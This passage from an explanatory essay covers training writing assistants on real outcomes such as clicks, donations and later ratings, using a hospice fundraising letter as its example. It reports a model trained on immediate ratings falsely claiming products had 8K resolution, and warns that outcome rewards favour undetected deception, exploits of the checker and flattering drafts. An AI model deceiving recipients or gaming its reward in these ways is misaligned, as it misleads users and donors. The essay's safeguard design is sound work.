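| Qwen3-8B after training on clicks from earlier tests | 86.5% |
| A model about a thirteenth of that size after similar training | 83.2% |

Better prompting did not close the gap. When the researchers showed Claude Sonnet 5.5 the ten most similar pairs with their results, it picked the winner in 71.2% of cases.

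The untrained Qwen3-8B also systematically preferred headlines with a question mark, although readers clicked on them less. Opus 5.5 penalized question marks, but less than half as much as readers did. After Qwen3-8B was trained on clicks, its penalty was about the same as readers'. A reward model with the untrained model's preference would have taught a writing assistant to put more questions in headlines, which would have lost readers.

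These figures somewhat overstate the trained models' accuracy, because Jung and An kept only the clearest pair from each test, and about a third of the tests had no clear pair. The trained Qwen3-8B picked the best headline from the four or so in a test 46% of the time. Outcome training did not help on every task. It gave 78% accuracy at predicting which new short videos people would like, compared with 58% for a model that was only prompted. For news articles, an untrained model given the reader's past clicks did just as well as a trained one. For how long people watched a video, outcome training gave 56% accuracy, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

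It is not known whether donors behave more like headline readers or video viewers. If their gifts depend mostly on their bank balance and on how the hospice treated a relative, no amount of training on letters will enable a model to predict them well.

Other researchers have simulated whole experiments. Jung and An report that *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) found that raw answers from language models recovered only 39% of the true effect in the Upworthy tests. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) and a similar study, simulations matched the direction of the effect in past tests in 70% to 80% of cases. Simulated people also seem too easy to please. Jung and An cite a study in which simulated customers voiced only half as much resistance as real people who had decided not to buy. A hospice that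 relied on simulated donors would probably conclude that most of its letters were good.

### Asking again after the result

When only one person receives a message, the writer's later opinion may be the best signal available. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested having raters judge a shopping assistant's advice after learning its consequences. In one example, a shopper needed a television with 8K resolution. A model trained on immediate ratings falsely said that two of the three televisions had it, while a model trained on later ratings said that none did.

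Waiting for real shoppers to buy televisions would have been slow, so the researchers simulated the outcome. A language model played the shopper and decided what to buy. The simulation then showed whether the product met the shopper's needs, and the simulated shopper rated the advice afterwards. The assistant's claims could raise the shopper's expectations, for example by promising 8K resolution, but they had no effect on the features of the television or the simulated outcome.

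To check the result, 200 people each used one of the two trained models to choose a product. They rated the service after deciding, and again after those who bought a product learned whether it met their requirements.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
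| Usefulness of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, from buyers' decisions to return the product | 64% | 23% |

One of the models led people to decisions whose average usefulness was below 0, the score for buying nothing. The models would have seemed equally good if judged only by immediate satisfaction.

The outcome of a letter is harder to simulate than the outcome of a television purchase. The researchers' simulation could look up the answer in a table of every product's features, but no table lists how a manager will respond to a request for a raise. A simulated manager would have the weaknesses that Jung and An found in untrained models.

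A developer could instead ask real users, say two weeks later, whether the letter got the result they wanted and whether they would send it again. The developer should survey a random sample of users, not just those who come back on their own. The answers would still be less informative than an experiment. If the coordinator sends draft B and raises $1,064, she may be delighted, because she can't know that draft A would have raised $1,260.

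The shopper acts on the assistant's advice and has to live with the television, but donors, rather than the coordinator, act on the letter she writes. If a false promise in the letter brings in money, she will probably rate the assistant even more highly once she knows the result. Liang and colleagues' method protects whoever gives the rating, so protecting donors would require asking them for ratings.

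### What the assistant owes the recipient

Field outcomes have the same limitation. They measure whether the letter worked for the writer, so a fraudulent appeal that raises a lot of money would score highly. Replacing ratings with outcomes would correct writers' mistaken beliefs about what persuades people, but it would also reward any deception that recipients don't discover.

An assistant has to be on the writer's side in some sense. A job applicant who asks for a cover letter doesn't want a balanced assessment of her weaknesses, and employers know that cover letters are one-sided. The hospice can choose its most moving true story and leave out its dullest year. But it is hard to say where legitimate advocacy ends.

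Sharma and colleagues looked for three harms among an assistant's users: false beliefs, value judgments that replace the user's own, and actions that go against the user's values. A letter could also be tested for these harms to its recipients. Someone who gives $30 because she thinks it will save a family has a false belief. Someone who gives because an invented deadline frightened her may be acting against her own priorities. But a donor who cries at a true story, understands that $30 buys about an hour of nursing, and gives because she wants to fund that hour has suffered none of the three harms. The test therefore allows a letter to use emotion and selective emphasis, but not to create false beliefs or apply pressure.

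One difficult case is Draft B's mention of a supporter who has just given $250. Even if this is true, readers may think $250 is normal when most gifts are nearer $30. The test would probably require the letter to avoid that impression, for instance by including the typical gift.

Developers can already teach a model duties that raters don't enforce. Sharma and colleagues note that training now often includes examples generated from model specifications or constitutions, which are documents setting out how a model should behave, though human feedback still plays a central part. A written duty to recipients would make up for their absence from the ratings. But a model is unlikely to keep following a rule if breaking it earns a higher reward, as happened with El and Zou's instruction to stay truthful, so the reward must also reflect the duty.

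The duty to be honest disadvantages the writer most when the recipient can't check her claims and will never deal with her again. In those cases, she also has no selfish reason to be honest, so the recipient depends on the developer's rules for protection.

### A design for the donor letter

The hospice has too few lapsed donors to train an assistant on its own results. It has 2,000, but it would have to mail about 8,200 copies of each version to have an 80% chance of telling a 5% reply rate from a 6% one at the usual 5% significance level. A developer could instead work with 40 similar charities and use their mailings to correct a signal that is easier to collect. The figures in this example are invented.

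The assistant starts with a list of facts from the coordinator, such as the price of a night's nursing and the number of families on last winter's waiting list. It writes 16 drafts, and a checking program rejects every draft that makes a claim the list doesn't support. Draft B fails because it promises to transform a family's life. It can be considered again if it says instead that $30 pays for about an hour of nursing.

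This is an accuracy floor, so no amount of money raised can make up for an unsupported claim. If an unsupported claim only lowered a draft's score by two points, training would favor including it whenever it was expected to bring in three points' worth of gifts. The checker will make mistakes, though, and training will tend to produce drafts that exploit them. Drafts might also become vague, because nobody can disprove "your kindness means so much". So each draft also has to say what a typical gift pays for, and a person regularly inspects the highest-scoring drafts.

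The coordinator then removes any draft she wouldn't sign. She may know that the family in the birthday story never agreed to its use, which no panel or program could guess. Her preference among the remaining drafts doesn't affect their scores. For future versions of AdLlama, Jiang and colleagues suggest multiplying a text's expected clicks by the chance that the advertiser will choose it. For example, if a draft would bring in 50 gifts but only 20% of coordinators would send it, it would score 10. If another would bring in 40 gifts and 90% would send it, it would score 36. This avoids training a model to write letters nobody uses, but it also rewards the assistant for pleasing the writer, so a developer who adopted it would have to watch for flattering drafts.

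Next, for each charity, 200 former donors compare two of the surviving drafts and say which one they would be more likely to answer. They can stop reading whenever they like, as they could at home. At a dollar per comparison, this costs $8,000 for all 40 charities.

Each charity then mails both drafts, each to 1,000 randomly chosen donors. One charity's mailing is weak evidence of which draft is better, because when about 5% of donors reply, the difference in reply rates has a random error of about one percentage point. Across 40 charities, the error in the average difference falls to about 0.15 points. That is precise enough to show whether the panel's favorites bring in more replies, and in which cases they don't.

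| Panel's favorite draft | Charities | Its lead in reply rate | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| About as long as the other draft, or shorter | 25 | +0.9 pp | 0.2 pp |
| Much longer than the other draft | 15 | −0.4 pp | 0.25 pp |
| All | 40 | +0.4 pp | 0.15 pp |

The panel's favorites do better on average, but they do well only when they are not much longer than the alternative. A developer who looked only at the last row would miss this and keep using the panel unchanged. The panel evidently gives too much credit to length, perhaps because its members are more patient than people sorting their mail. The developer can correct for this by lowering the scores of long letters and training the reward model on the corrected scores. The real random errors would be somewhat larger than those in the table, since a feature that works for a hospice may not work for an animal shelter.

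The mailing also shows whether a letter annoys people. In the original example, 5 donors who received draft A and 16 who received draft B asked to leave the mailing list. A gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in 30, compared with about one time in 11 for the gap in gifts. The hospice would therefore have better evidence that B drives donors away than that it raises less money. The developer would have to decide how much future giving each departure costs and subtract that from the score.

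Some months later, the charities tell a sample of donors what their gifts paid for and ask whether they would make the same decision again. If many donors who read one version say no, that version misled them, even though every sentence passed the checker. Liang and colleagues collected the same kind of later rating from shoppers.

After each round of training, the assistant will write letters unlike those the charities have tested, so the panel's ratings will need a new correction. Jiang and colleagues trained AdLlama only once on past results and recommend feeding the results of its own ads back into training. For the charities, this would mean testing new drafts with each year's appeal. The mailings would add little cost because the charities would be writing to these donors anyway. Every donor would get a letter that the charity considers truthful and is willing to sign.

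Much of this can't be done for a message to one person. Nobody can send 1,000 managers the same request for a raise from the same employee, and a panel of other managers doesn't know what she has been like to work with for six years. The developer can still apply the accuracy floor, leave the final decision to her, and ask her later how the conversation went.
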